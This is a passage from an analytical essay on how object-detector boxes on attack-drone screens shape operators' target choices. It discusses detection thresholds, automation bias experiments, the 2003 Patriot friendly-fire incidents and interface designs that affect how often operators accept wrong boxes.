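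Saying that an operator did not select the target need not excuse him. If he had ten seconds and a clear picture but did not look, he had the time and the power to refuse. Selecting the target was his job, and neglecting it is a reason to blame him. An operator who got one second and a blurred box could not have done the job, and much of the blame belongs with those who gave it to him. Saying that both operators "selected a target" hides this difference.

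## How the detector's boxes limit what the operator can choose

Even an operator who carefully examines every box on his screen may have no say in which objects get one. The makers chose the detector's classes long before the flight, and somebody set the detection threshold. How much these decisions restrict him depends on whether he can attack an object that has no box and whether he would notice it.

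### What the candidate set contains

Suppose that the detector gives each object x that it finds in the picture a score s(x), and that the detection threshold is t. The candidate set is then

C(t) = {x : s(x) ≥ t},

or all the objects that score at least t.

With a boxes-only interface, the operator can attack one object in C(t) or none. If the set contains three trucks, he has four options. If it is empty, he can only hold off. An interface with a free mark also lets him put a cursor on anything else he can see.

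A visible object may lack a box because its score is too low, which a lower threshold would fix, or because the makers never trained the detector on that kind of object. ZIR's published classes include infantry and cars but not motorcycles, so a soldier on a motorcycle might get an "infantry" box or none. Without a box, an operator with a boxes-only interface could not attack the soldier, even after watching him carry ammunition to the front all morning.

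With ZIR, the set of targets the operator can choose from also changes during the flight, because the recognition range depends on the type of target. The developer has not said which types are recognised from farthest away, but large vehicles seem likely. If so, an operator flying towards a tank with soldiers beside it would at first see a box only on the tank. If he had to lock on early because the link was failing, the detector's range would have partly determined his choice of target.

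A boxes-only interface can also protect some civilian objects from the operator's mistakes. For example, it stops a hurried operator from attacking a farm building that resembles none of the trained classes. But whoever removes the free mark also prevents the operator from correcting the detector's omissions.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A detector can miss a target, leaving it without a box, or raise a false alarm by putting a box on something that is not a target. For any given detector, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

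Suppose a unit's drones film 1,000 objects over a few weeks, of which 50 are lawful targets. At a lenient threshold, the detector draws boxes around 90 per cent of the targets and 5 per cent of the other 950 objects. At a strict threshold, it draws boxes around 70 per cent of the targets and 1 per cent of the other objects.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on lawful targets | 45 | 35 |
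| Boxes on other objects | about 48 | about 10 |
| Lawful targets without a box | 5 | 15 |
| Share of boxes that are wrong | 51% | 21% |

More than half of the boxes at the lenient threshold are wrong because other objects far outnumber the targets, as on the road with 900 civilian trucks. The strict threshold removes about 38 wrong boxes, but it also removes the boxes on ten targets.

Which threshold is better depends on how well the operators check the boxes. If they accept every box, the lenient threshold leads to about 48 wrong attacks and the strict one to about ten. If they reject four in five wrong boxes, the lenient threshold also leads to only about ten wrong attacks, and it still puts boxes around ten more targets than the strict one. An army that trusts its operators to check the boxes therefore has a reason to prefer the lenient threshold. But it also gives them about twice as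 many boxes to check, which may make it harder for them to stay careful.

De Maio and Becker (1994), in *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, built this trade-off between finding targets and avoiding false alarms into a helicopter simulator for the US Army. Crews used one simulated aid that had only an infrared camera and a better one that combined the camera with radar, each set to find either 60 or 90 per cent of the targets. Going from 60 to 90 per cent raised the number of false alarms per scan of the area from 3.6 to 19.8 with the camera alone, and from 0.6 to 4.5 with radar added. De Maio and Becker chose these numbers as representative combinations and did not measure them on real equipment, but the figures illustrate how much a better detector can reduce the false alarms that come with finding more targets, though it does not eliminate them.

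The person who sets the threshold on an attack drone may be an engineer at the manufacturer or a technician in the unit. He doesn't select any particular target, since he has never seen the trucks. He is like a recruiter who passes on only the applications above a certain test score. The manager chooses whom to hire from the shortlist, but she can't choose the applicants below the cutoff and may not know that they applied. A manager who can ask for all the applications is in something like the position of an operator with a free mark. With a boxes-only interface and the strict threshold, the operator can't select 15 of the 50 lawful targets, ten of them only because whoever set the threshold preferred fewer false alarms.

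### Correct labels on unlawful targets

The wrong boxes in this example could include a woodpile that the detector mislabelled as a truck and a farmer's truck that it labelled correctly.

Suppose 100 vans drive down a road, 40 of them civilian, and the detector puts a box labelled "van" around each one. The detector has made no mistake, but the operators must refuse 40 of the boxes. No confidence threshold can separate the two kinds, because a civilian van looks as much like a van as a military one does. Raising the threshold would remove boxes from both at about the same rate, so about 40 per cent of the remaining boxes would still be on civilian vans.

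Makers could train the detector to tell military vans from civilian ones if the military vans carried markings or camouflage, but not if the vans differ only in what they carry or who is driving. A commander can still lower the civilian share by sending drones only to roads that civilians have left. As detectors improve, woodpiles will become less of a problem, and correctly labelled civilian vans will probably make up a growing share of the boxes that operators ought to refuse.

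The label "car" therefore doesn't settle whether anyone may attack the car. The label "infantry" doesn't settle the question either, though it seems to come closer because soldiers are normally lawful targets in a war. The law of war forbids attacking soldiers who have clearly surrendered, or whose wounds have left them unable to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A detector that draws an "infantry" box around a soldier with his hands up has classified him correctly, even though killing him would be a crime.

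Makers could add a separate class to the detector for soldiers with raised hands, which might detect some surrenders. A soldier lying still in a ditch is harder to classify. He may be dying or hiding with his rifle ready, and the two can look the same from 150 metres. Even a reliable "wounded" label would not be enough, since a wounded man who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. His status depends on what he does over several seconds or minutes, such as throwing his rifle away, which an operator may see but the label leaves out.

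A US Army experiment, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), tested a simpler judgment, which side a soldier is on. Forty soldiers in virtual-reality headsets guarded an entry point while simulated soldiers walked towards them one at a time among civilians. Participants had to shoot each one or let him pass, depending on his camouflage. To make the task harder, the researchers blended a friendly and an enemy pattern in different proportions. Participants were wrong 6.6 per cent of the time with a pure pattern and 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, with an almost even blend.

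In some rounds, a yellow box or a soft glow marked the approaching soldier. Neither had a clear effect on the number of mistakes, which is unsurprising, because the mark showed only where he was and not which side he was on. Participants misjudged 31 per cent of the friendly soldiers and 15 per cent of the enemies, so they tended to see an enemy when the evidence was poor. If drone operators have the same tendency, a correct "infantry" box over a blurred figure would still leave an operator who is inclined to attack to decide which side the figure is on.

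### What boxes do to the search for other objects

The case for drawing boxes is that people find marked objects more easily. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested this with 16 people, half of them from the military. Each searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain shown on the walls of a room. For some targets, an arrow on a simulated helmet display pointed to the target and turned into a frame once it came into view. This cue always appeared for tanks, half the time for mines and never for soldiers, so the study could compare mines with and without it.

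Participants found cued mines much faster than uncued ones, but no more accurately, since they found nearly all the mines either way. They could keep searching until they found something, which a drone operator with five seconds left cannot do. If he would need ten seconds to find a gun under a camouflage net without a box and three seconds with one, he would find it in time only with the box.

Other evidence supports this advantage but does not quantify it for drones. Graybeal, a psychologist at a US Army research centre, and his colleagues had soldiers search scenes with no cues, perfect cues and cues that pointed slightly off the target. The cues helped substantially, but less so as they became less precise. After field tests of target recognition on small drones in 2025, a squad leader quoted in the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* called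 the technology "a game changer" for people who have trouble finding targets. ZIR's developer told Militarnyi that the module can even recognise equipment hidden among trees. Graybeal's experiments deserve more weight than these two claims, because the squad leader spoke in an article that promotes the army's own research and the developer is selling a product.

The same cues can make people overlook what lies beside them, an effect psychologists call attentional tunnelling. On one search in ten, Yeh and her colleagues also placed an uncued nuclear device within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. They made the device stand out more than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority. Participants found it 72 per cent of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53 per cent of the time when it was near a cued tank.

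The cue may not account for all of the 19-percentage-point difference. A tank might attract more attention than a soldier even without an arrow. Each search also ended after one report, so a participant who reported the tank might have noticed the device a moment later. This limits what the experiment reveals about human vision, but it makes the task more like an attack with a one-way drone. An operator who clicks on the first box he sees has used up his drone, so spotting something more important a second later makes little difference.

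Yeh and Wickens studied a task closer to a drone operator's in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), in which 16 military personnel piloted a simulated uncrewed aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. The cues were either always right or right 75 per cent of the time. They again helped participants find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones, and both effects were weaker when the cues were less reliable. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), Yeh also found that people noticed more of the unexpected targets next to a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable.

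Improving a detector could therefore lead an operator to look less at the rest of the picture, because he may trust the detector more when it draws fewer wrong boxes. This matters even if he never wants to attack anything outside the boxes. A child on a bicycle beside a correctly boxed army truck may have no box, yet the child could be the best reason to refuse the attack. If the box draws the operator's attention away from the child, he loses evidence he needs to judge whether the attack would be lawful.

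The 2022 Army experiment found much less tunnelling. While judging the approaching soldier, participants also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Marking the soldier with a box or a glow had little effect on how well they reported civilians. Participants waited slightly longer to decide about the soldier when he was boxed, letting him come to within 25 metres on average, compared with 27.7 metres when he had no mark.

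The different result may come from how the researchers set up the task. They deliberately put false marks on about a third of the civilians, so participants usually had three or four wrongly marked people in view and had good reason not to rely on the marks. This would fit the 2001 finding that unreliable cues cause less tunnelling. Participants also knew that somebody might appear in a window, whereas the nuclear device was rare. Drone operators watching for a second vehicle may do as well as these soldiers did, but the experiment is weaker evidence that operators would notice things they have no reason to expect.

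*Errors in visual search* describes a distinction from radiology between targets that a searcher never looks at and targets that he looks at briefly but fails to report. An operator can miss an uncued object in either way, and a free mark doesn't help in either case because he has to recognise an object before he can put a cursor on it. He may also stop searching too soon, which Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, link to cues that are relevant to what the person is looking for. A box around a possible target is a highly relevant cue.

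### Ranking and the unused free mark

De Maio and Becker's simulator let crews mark vehicles that its detection aid had not boxed, so it gives some idea of how much crews use that freedom. Twelve Apache attack helicopter aviators had to list the military vehicles in an area that contained up to 14. In some runs, they searched by hand with an infrared camera. In others, the aid scanned the area and they accepted or rejected each detection. They could also touch any vehicle the aid had missed to add it to the list.

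The aid ranked its detections and showed the first 18 as small pictures, six at a time. To see the rest, the aviators had to go through the scan frame by frame. At the lower threshold, with 14 real targets, the camera-only aid produced about 32 detections on average, so about 14 detections fell outside the first 18.

The ranking depended on how easily the aid could detect an object, which has little to do with how dangerous or important the object is. The researchers had given cows the same detectability bonus as tanks, and trucks a small penalty, so a cow would rank above an enemy truck at the same distance. Ranking targets by detection score on an attack drone could go wrong in a similar way, and an operator who always attacked the top entry would be choosing whatever was easiest to recognise.

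The aviators left only 42 of 3,095 targets off their lists across all conditions, and they did no worse with the aid than without it. But more than half of the targets they missed with the aid had never appeared on their screens, because the aid had failed to detect them and the aviators had not opened the frames that contained them.

The aviators could have searched each whole scan for unmarked vehicles, but a scan consisted of 92 frames, and they found going through them slow and monotonous. They concentrated on the area around the main group of vehicles. In the sample records that De Maio and Becker print, aviators searching by hand covered between 150 and more than 400 square degrees of the scene, although their assigned area was only 270. With the aid, they covered between 48 and slightly over 100, although they were still allowed to choose an unmarked vehicle anywhere in the assigned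 area.

Lowering the threshold reduced the number of targets the aviators never saw, but they took longer to finish their lists because they had more false alarms to reject. De Maio and Becker blamed the clumsy frame-by-frame display more than the threshold. The test was also easy in some respects, because the vehicles were stationary and stood out clearly in the infrared picture. De Maio and Becker expected an aid to improve accuracy more in poor conditions, when people find fewer targets on their own.

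The aid's biggest benefit was crew safety. It cut the helicopter's exposure to the enemy from 258 seconds to between 37 and 61. After the scan, the helicopter dropped back behind cover, where the aviators did most of their checking on stored pictures. An FPV pilot has a single live picture, so he doesn't have to open 92 frames to find an unboxed truck. But he has to look for it while the drone is closing in on the boxed one, and any time he spends on the rest of the picture leaves less for checking what is in the box.

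## How often people accept a machine's target proposals

An operator who has time to study a box and is free to refuse it may still click on it just because the software drew it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the standard definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong output, for example by clicking on a box around a delivery van. They make an omission error when they miss something because the machine did not flag it, for example by letting an army truck pass when the software drew no box around it.

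People can also wrongly reject sound machine advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. Training drone operators to distrust every target a machine proposes could therefore also lead to deaths.

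### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people decide whether to fire a missile in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images of places for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian-ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, participants answered again, and then they either fired or withdrew.

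The robot agreed with the participant in a random half of the rounds and disagreed in the rest, so its verdicts carried no useful information. Participants did not know this, though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. Nobody told them after a round who had been right.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 laboratory participants changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and the 423 online participants did so 67.3 per cent of the time. When it agreed, they almost never changed. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent for first answers to 53.8 per cent after a disagreement. Online, it fell from 65 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. Decisions to fire or withdraw followed the same pattern, and went against the participant's first identification in about two-thirds of disagreements.

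People who gave way had been less sure of their first answer. In the laboratory, they had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Participants also gave way more often if they considered the robot intelligent. Its appearance mattered little. The version most like a drone's screen showed its answer only in a text box, and people still gave way to it 65.1 per cent of the time.

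Participants showed some signs of caution. Those who had first identified civilians were less willing to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies, and participants changed their minds less often when their first answer had been right.

Participants also became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although it agreed or disagreed at random. An operator who already suspects that a truck is military may likewise become more confident when the detector draws a box around it, even if the blurred picture has led both him and the detector to misidentify it.

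These percentages probably overstate how often a drone operator with a good picture would defer to the machine. Holbrook and colleagues tested memory, and once the symbol had gone, nothing in the image could show participants whether they or the robot had been right, whereas an operator can look at a possible target again. The results are more relevant to attacks in which the video is too poor for the operator to check the machine's label, though Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

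### Identifying aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, a task in which they could often check the advice. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to tell whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

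After their first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or still in training, and whether the recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, so it isn't directly comparable with the much higher rates in Holbrook's experiments. If the advice was right half the time at random, it contradicted the first answer in about half the rounds. If hardly anyone changed their answer when the advice agreed with them, people changed it in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

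More skilled participants relied less on the AI. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. People changed their answers three or four percentage points more often in harder rounds. They were also more likely to follow an adviser described as well tested.

Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a moderate background in AI would change their answer after AI advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. The differences are modest, but if they hold for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make operators more likely to accept a target the machine proposes.

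### Whether training protects people

Most volunteers in these experiments had never had to identify a target. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that about half of the studies it examined acknowledged the limits of testing people on tasks outside their expertise.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to how often the civilians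 switched.

The cadets' military education may explain this, but they were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they could not adjust for some other factors, such as how hard each group tried. Both groups' switching rates also understate how often people followed bad advice, because they include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the advice had nothing to change.

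Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. Only about half the rounds can have offered correct advice, so this figure would mean that participants rejected nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to accept. The count probably includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to answer again.

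*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the case where a machine draws a box around a proposed target. In 2024, participants viewed simulated battlefield scenes and decided whether to shoot, sometimes with software that detected, tracked and labelled objects on the screen. In fairly simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes, the software had no significant effect, good or bad, on their choices.

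This fits the other experiments, in which people relied on the machine more when they were unsure or the task was hard. A box around a tank in open ground may therefore have very little influence, while a box around a blurred vehicle 2,000 metres away could have much more. But Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues' result covers only the simple scenes, so it does not show the stronger influence in hard ones.

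In some experiments, people trusted machines less than they trusted other people. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a computer system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for assuming that it dominates targeting.

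He is right that they often assume it without evidence. But comparing approval rates for two sources does not show whether people catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose participants approve 80 per cent of the strikes officers propose and 70 per cent of those a computer proposes. They are warier of the computer, but the computer's strikes they approve could still include every mistaken one.

People may also trust a machine to identify objects even when they distrust its moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, participants who received a robot's advice on a moral dilemma often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none said they had followed it blindly. A proposed box only labels an object, a task many people expect a computer to do well.

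The best evidence that even experts accept a machine's wrong suggestions comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones.

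Unlike Holbrook's participants, the radiologists could see the evidence for themselves and had years of practice in reading it. Reading a mammogram is a different skill from recognising a truck, but the study is good evidence that automation bias is not limited to amateurs.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Participants in an experiment know that nobody will die if they make a mistake. Shereshevsky's findings suggest that higher stakes would make them more cautious about a machine's advice. In a real case involving the US Army's Patriot air defence system, however, the crew's own lives seemed to be at stake, which gave them a reason to act quickly on the machine's warning.

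During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first, on 23 March 2003, was a British Tornado. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was flying straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a missile, so they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

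The British board of inquiry found fault with the machines and the procedures. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's own identification system had failed, The Register (2004) reported. The army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed the rules of engagement. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

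In April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A military investigation found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). If they were relying on the same radar data and software, each extra person added little protection. A second drone operator could likewise add little protection if asked to approve a target box based on the same video as the first.

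The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put more emphasis on how the army had set up and used the system. According to MIT Technology Review, the board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and had operators trust the software, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. The batteries also had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and could have warned them.

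According to the board's figures, reported by SpaceNews, there were nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and about 41,000 friendly sorties in 30 days. That is roughly 4,600 friendly flights for every missile. If the batteries had tracked all those flights and mistaken only one in 4,600 for a missile, they would have had about as many false alarms as real ballistic missiles. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

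The army already had reason to doubt the Patriot system's identifications. According to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), exercises had shown too low a rate of positive identification. The briefing urged crews to operate the system manually.

The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado acted on a wrong symbol, which fits the definition of a commission error. A more sceptical crew might not have avoided it, because the crew did check, the check failed, and they had no other quick way to find out what was approaching. CNAS, a Washington think tank, attributes both incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures. The incidents are therefore better evidence about organisations than about individual psychology. An army's training and procedures can lead operators to accept a machine's proposals almost automatically,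 whatever their natural tendencies.

### Why a high acceptance rate can be misleading

A high acceptance rate is what one would expect from careful operators with a good detector. Suppose that a share p of the boxes are on lawful targets, that operators accept a share a of those boxes, and that they accept a share b of the wrong ones. Their overall acceptance rate is then

A = pa + (1 − p)b.

If 95 per cent of the boxes are right and operators accept 96 per cent of all boxes, they may be accepting every correct box and only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, or every wrong box and all but a few of the correct ones. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, and only b measures how many errors the operators miss.

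In Holbrook's experiments, following the robot reduced accuracy because its advice was random. A good detector might be right more often than the operator. Suppose the detector classifies vehicles correctly 95 per cent of the time and the operator 80 per cent, their errors are independent, and half the vehicles are military. When the detector labels a vehicle military and the operator thinks it is civilian, the detector is right about 83 per cent of the time. An operator who always deferred to it would classify more vehicles correctly than one who relied on his own judgement.

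This is a strong argument for taking the detector seriously, but it depends on what share of the vehicles in the area are military. If only one in ten is, the operator will be right in about 65 per cent of these disagreements, even though he is less accurate than the detector. The detector and the operator also work from the same video, so they will often make the same mistakes.

Even where deferring to the detector is sensible on average, it removes the protection that the confirming click is supposed to provide. If the operator accepts every proposed box, the two together are no more accurate than the detector alone. The operator improves accuracy only by rejecting some wrong boxes without rejecting too many correct ones.

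Better detectors may make mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions shown to the radiologists were wrong. An operator whose detector is wrong once in 20 boxes has less reason to expect a mistake, so he might miss a larger share of the mistakes but still attack fewer wrong targets overall.

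### The missing combat figures

There appear to be no published data on how often operators accept or refuse proposed boxes in combat. The experiments cannot provide a figure, because their participants usually answered before they received any advice, whereas an operator may first notice a vehicle because it has a box around it. The Azov videos cannot provide one either, because they show only confirmed attacks.

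Evidence from other targeting systems is also disputed. Early reports claimed that Israeli personnel had only seconds to decide on each target proposed by Lavender, a system that searches databases for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think those reports were probably wrong. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

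A unit could calculate its acceptance rate if its software recorded every proposed target and whether the operator accepted it. Finding out how many errors the operators missed would be harder, because somebody would have to establish what each proposed target actually was, including the ones the operators refused. After a strike far behind the front, the only evidence may be the few seconds of video that the operator saw.

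## Display and control choices that raise or lower acceptance

Designers can change how often operators accept wrong boxes by recolouring the boxes, hiding the scores or moving a button, without altering the detector. But most changes that make operators check more carefully also slow them down, and a drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour covers 33 metres every second.

Few of the relevant experiments involve drones. Most use letters, satellite photographs, X-rays or meals, so the results are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

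### One box or several

An operator who sees a single box can check it quickly but may look less carefully at everything else. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, had online participants look for a perfect T among L-like shapes on a cloudy background. Simulated software put a blue box around the supposed T. The box was correct in about 50 to 95 per cent of the images, depending on the group.

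When the box was on an L and there was no T, participants only had to look inside the box to see the mistake. Almost all of them saw it when the software was often wrong, but they caught significantly fewer of these mistakes when it was right 95 per cent of the time. A T without a box was much harder to notice. Participants gave the right answer for fewer than 70 per cent of these images at every level of software accuracy, whereas a separate group who saw no boxes found about 74 per cent of the Ts. The comparison may understate the harm, because the researchers recruited more reliable workers for the experiment with boxes.

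Several boxes did not have this drawback in the experiments reported in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016). Participants searched satellite photographs that each contained one McDonald's restaurant or none. They found 62.8 per cent of the restaurants when a neural network had drawn red boxes around likely places, compared with 43.9 per cent without boxes. When the restaurant had no box, they did about as well as people who saw no boxes.

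The network drew six boxes per photograph on average, so at least five of the six were usually wrong, and participants had good reason to keep looking elsewhere. A drone operator whose detector is nearly always right has less reason to keep looking. Neither experiment compared one box with several on the same pictures, so differences between the tasks could also explain the different results.

Ranking the boxes can undo the benefit of showing several. If one box has a "1" beside it, an operator in a hurry may examine only that one. A preselected default favors one box more strongly, because the confirm button already applies to it. Accepting that box takes one press, while choosing another takes at least two actions. A designer could avoid this by starting with nothing selected, so that the operator has to point at an object before he can attack it, which would take perhaps a second longer.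 These experiments did not vary ranking or defaults, so they do not show how many wrong attacks the extra step would prevent.

### Colour and wording

A red box labelled "target" gives the operator a conclusion before he has reached his own, while a grey box labelled "vehicle" leaves him to judge whether attacking the object is permitted. In the Azov footage, a box turns red only after the operator confirms it, so the colour shows a decision he has already made. The purple priority marks are more likely to influence him because they appear while he is still deciding.

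The most neutral design would put the same box around everything of the relevant kind. *Errors in visual search* describes an experiment in which every letter in the picture had an identical yellow square around it, which showed people where to look but not which letter to pick. On a drone, this would mean a box around every vehicle, including civilian ones. That might work on a nearly empty road, but in a town the boxes would cover the screen.

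Commanders can also try to direct operators' attention through instructions. In later experiments, Matzen and colleagues told some participants that certain kinds of image mattered most. This did little to help them catch boxes on the wrong letter, but participants told to take particular care over images without a T found more of the Ts that the software had missed. An instruction such as "check that the road is clear" might therefore help an operator notice a cyclist with no box, but it probably wouldn't make him examine the boxed truck more carefully.

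A "combat-proven" label on the screen could raise acceptance even where the detector works badly, much as the description "well tested" swayed the cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment.

### Showing the score

If the operator can see that a box scored 0.55, he has a reason to look twice. In a breast-cancer study, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less often and took longer to diagnose when it displayed low confidence. High confidence raised their trust slightly. Clinicians usually have time for a longer look, but a drone operator who hesitates over a low score may lose the link.

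Displayed scores also affect how sure people feel about their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. The difference was small but statistically significant.

There is less evidence that a score helps people catch mistakes. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which showing people scores brought their trust closer to the model's real performance but did not, by itself, improve the decisions they made with the model. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, although its influence varied with the quality of the explanation.

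A score is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the boxes that score 0.8 are correct. *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so many of their confident answers are wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.95 for "van" has no bearing on who is driving, but it could still make a drone operator feel surer about attacking.

### Graded alarms and graded shading

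When a low threshold produces many false alarms, people respond more slowly or stop responding, the "cry wolf" effect described in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. In the driving experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. This finding may not transfer to drones, because a driver can see the road directly and loses little by ignoring a warning, while an operator with a blurred picture has much less information.

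A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, distinguishes a possible danger from a probable one. This could let a detector keep its weak detections without presenting every detection as equally certain. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a study of cockpit alerts about nearby aircraft, called for more research on whether such alarms help.

Kneusel and Mozer compared boxes with red shading as ways to mark possible restaurants on satellite photographs. The shading was stronger where the network gave a higher probability of a restaurant. With shading, participants found 70.7 per cent of the restaurants, about eight percentage points more than with boxes. They also found more of the restaurants that scored too low to get a box, because these could still have a faint tint. In another experiment, participants took 5.2 seconds on average to find a restaurant with shading and 7.4 seconds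 with boxes.

With shading, participants spent 11.3 seconds on an empty photograph before giving up, compared with 9.6 seconds with boxes. A drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour would travel 57 metres in the extra 1.7 seconds. In a stricter test without feedback on each click, shading again did better than boxes, with participants finding 34 per cent of restaurants rather than 29 per cent. But with either kind of mark, they picked something out in more of the empty photographs than they did with no marks. Shading might therefore help an operator find a hidden gun without making him any less likely to attack something harmless, such as a woodpile, by mistake.

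Shading is not clearly better for every task. Matzen and colleagues report that in their earlier study of a similar letter search, boxes worked better than other ways of showing the software's output. Kneusel and Mozer's participants were novices at reading satellite photographs, and the researchers left open how much experts would benefit.

The display could also show the score only when the operator asks for it. Kneusel and Mozer cite research on mammography software that let readers query a spot for a suspiciousness score. Readers told tumours from harmless tissue better with this software than with conventional software that marked spots for them. The reader has to notice a spot before asking about it, so the advice comes after a first judgement.

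### Judging before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they follow a machine. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace.

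Some participants immediately saw the suggestion with a short explanation, and some of them also saw how confident the AI was when it was uncertain. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers call these last three designs cognitive forcing functions.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its suggestion at once accepted it 64 per cent of the time and chose the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. With the forcing designs, participants accepted the wrong suggestion 48 per cent of the time and chose the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time. People without any AI chose correctly in 49 per cent of the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

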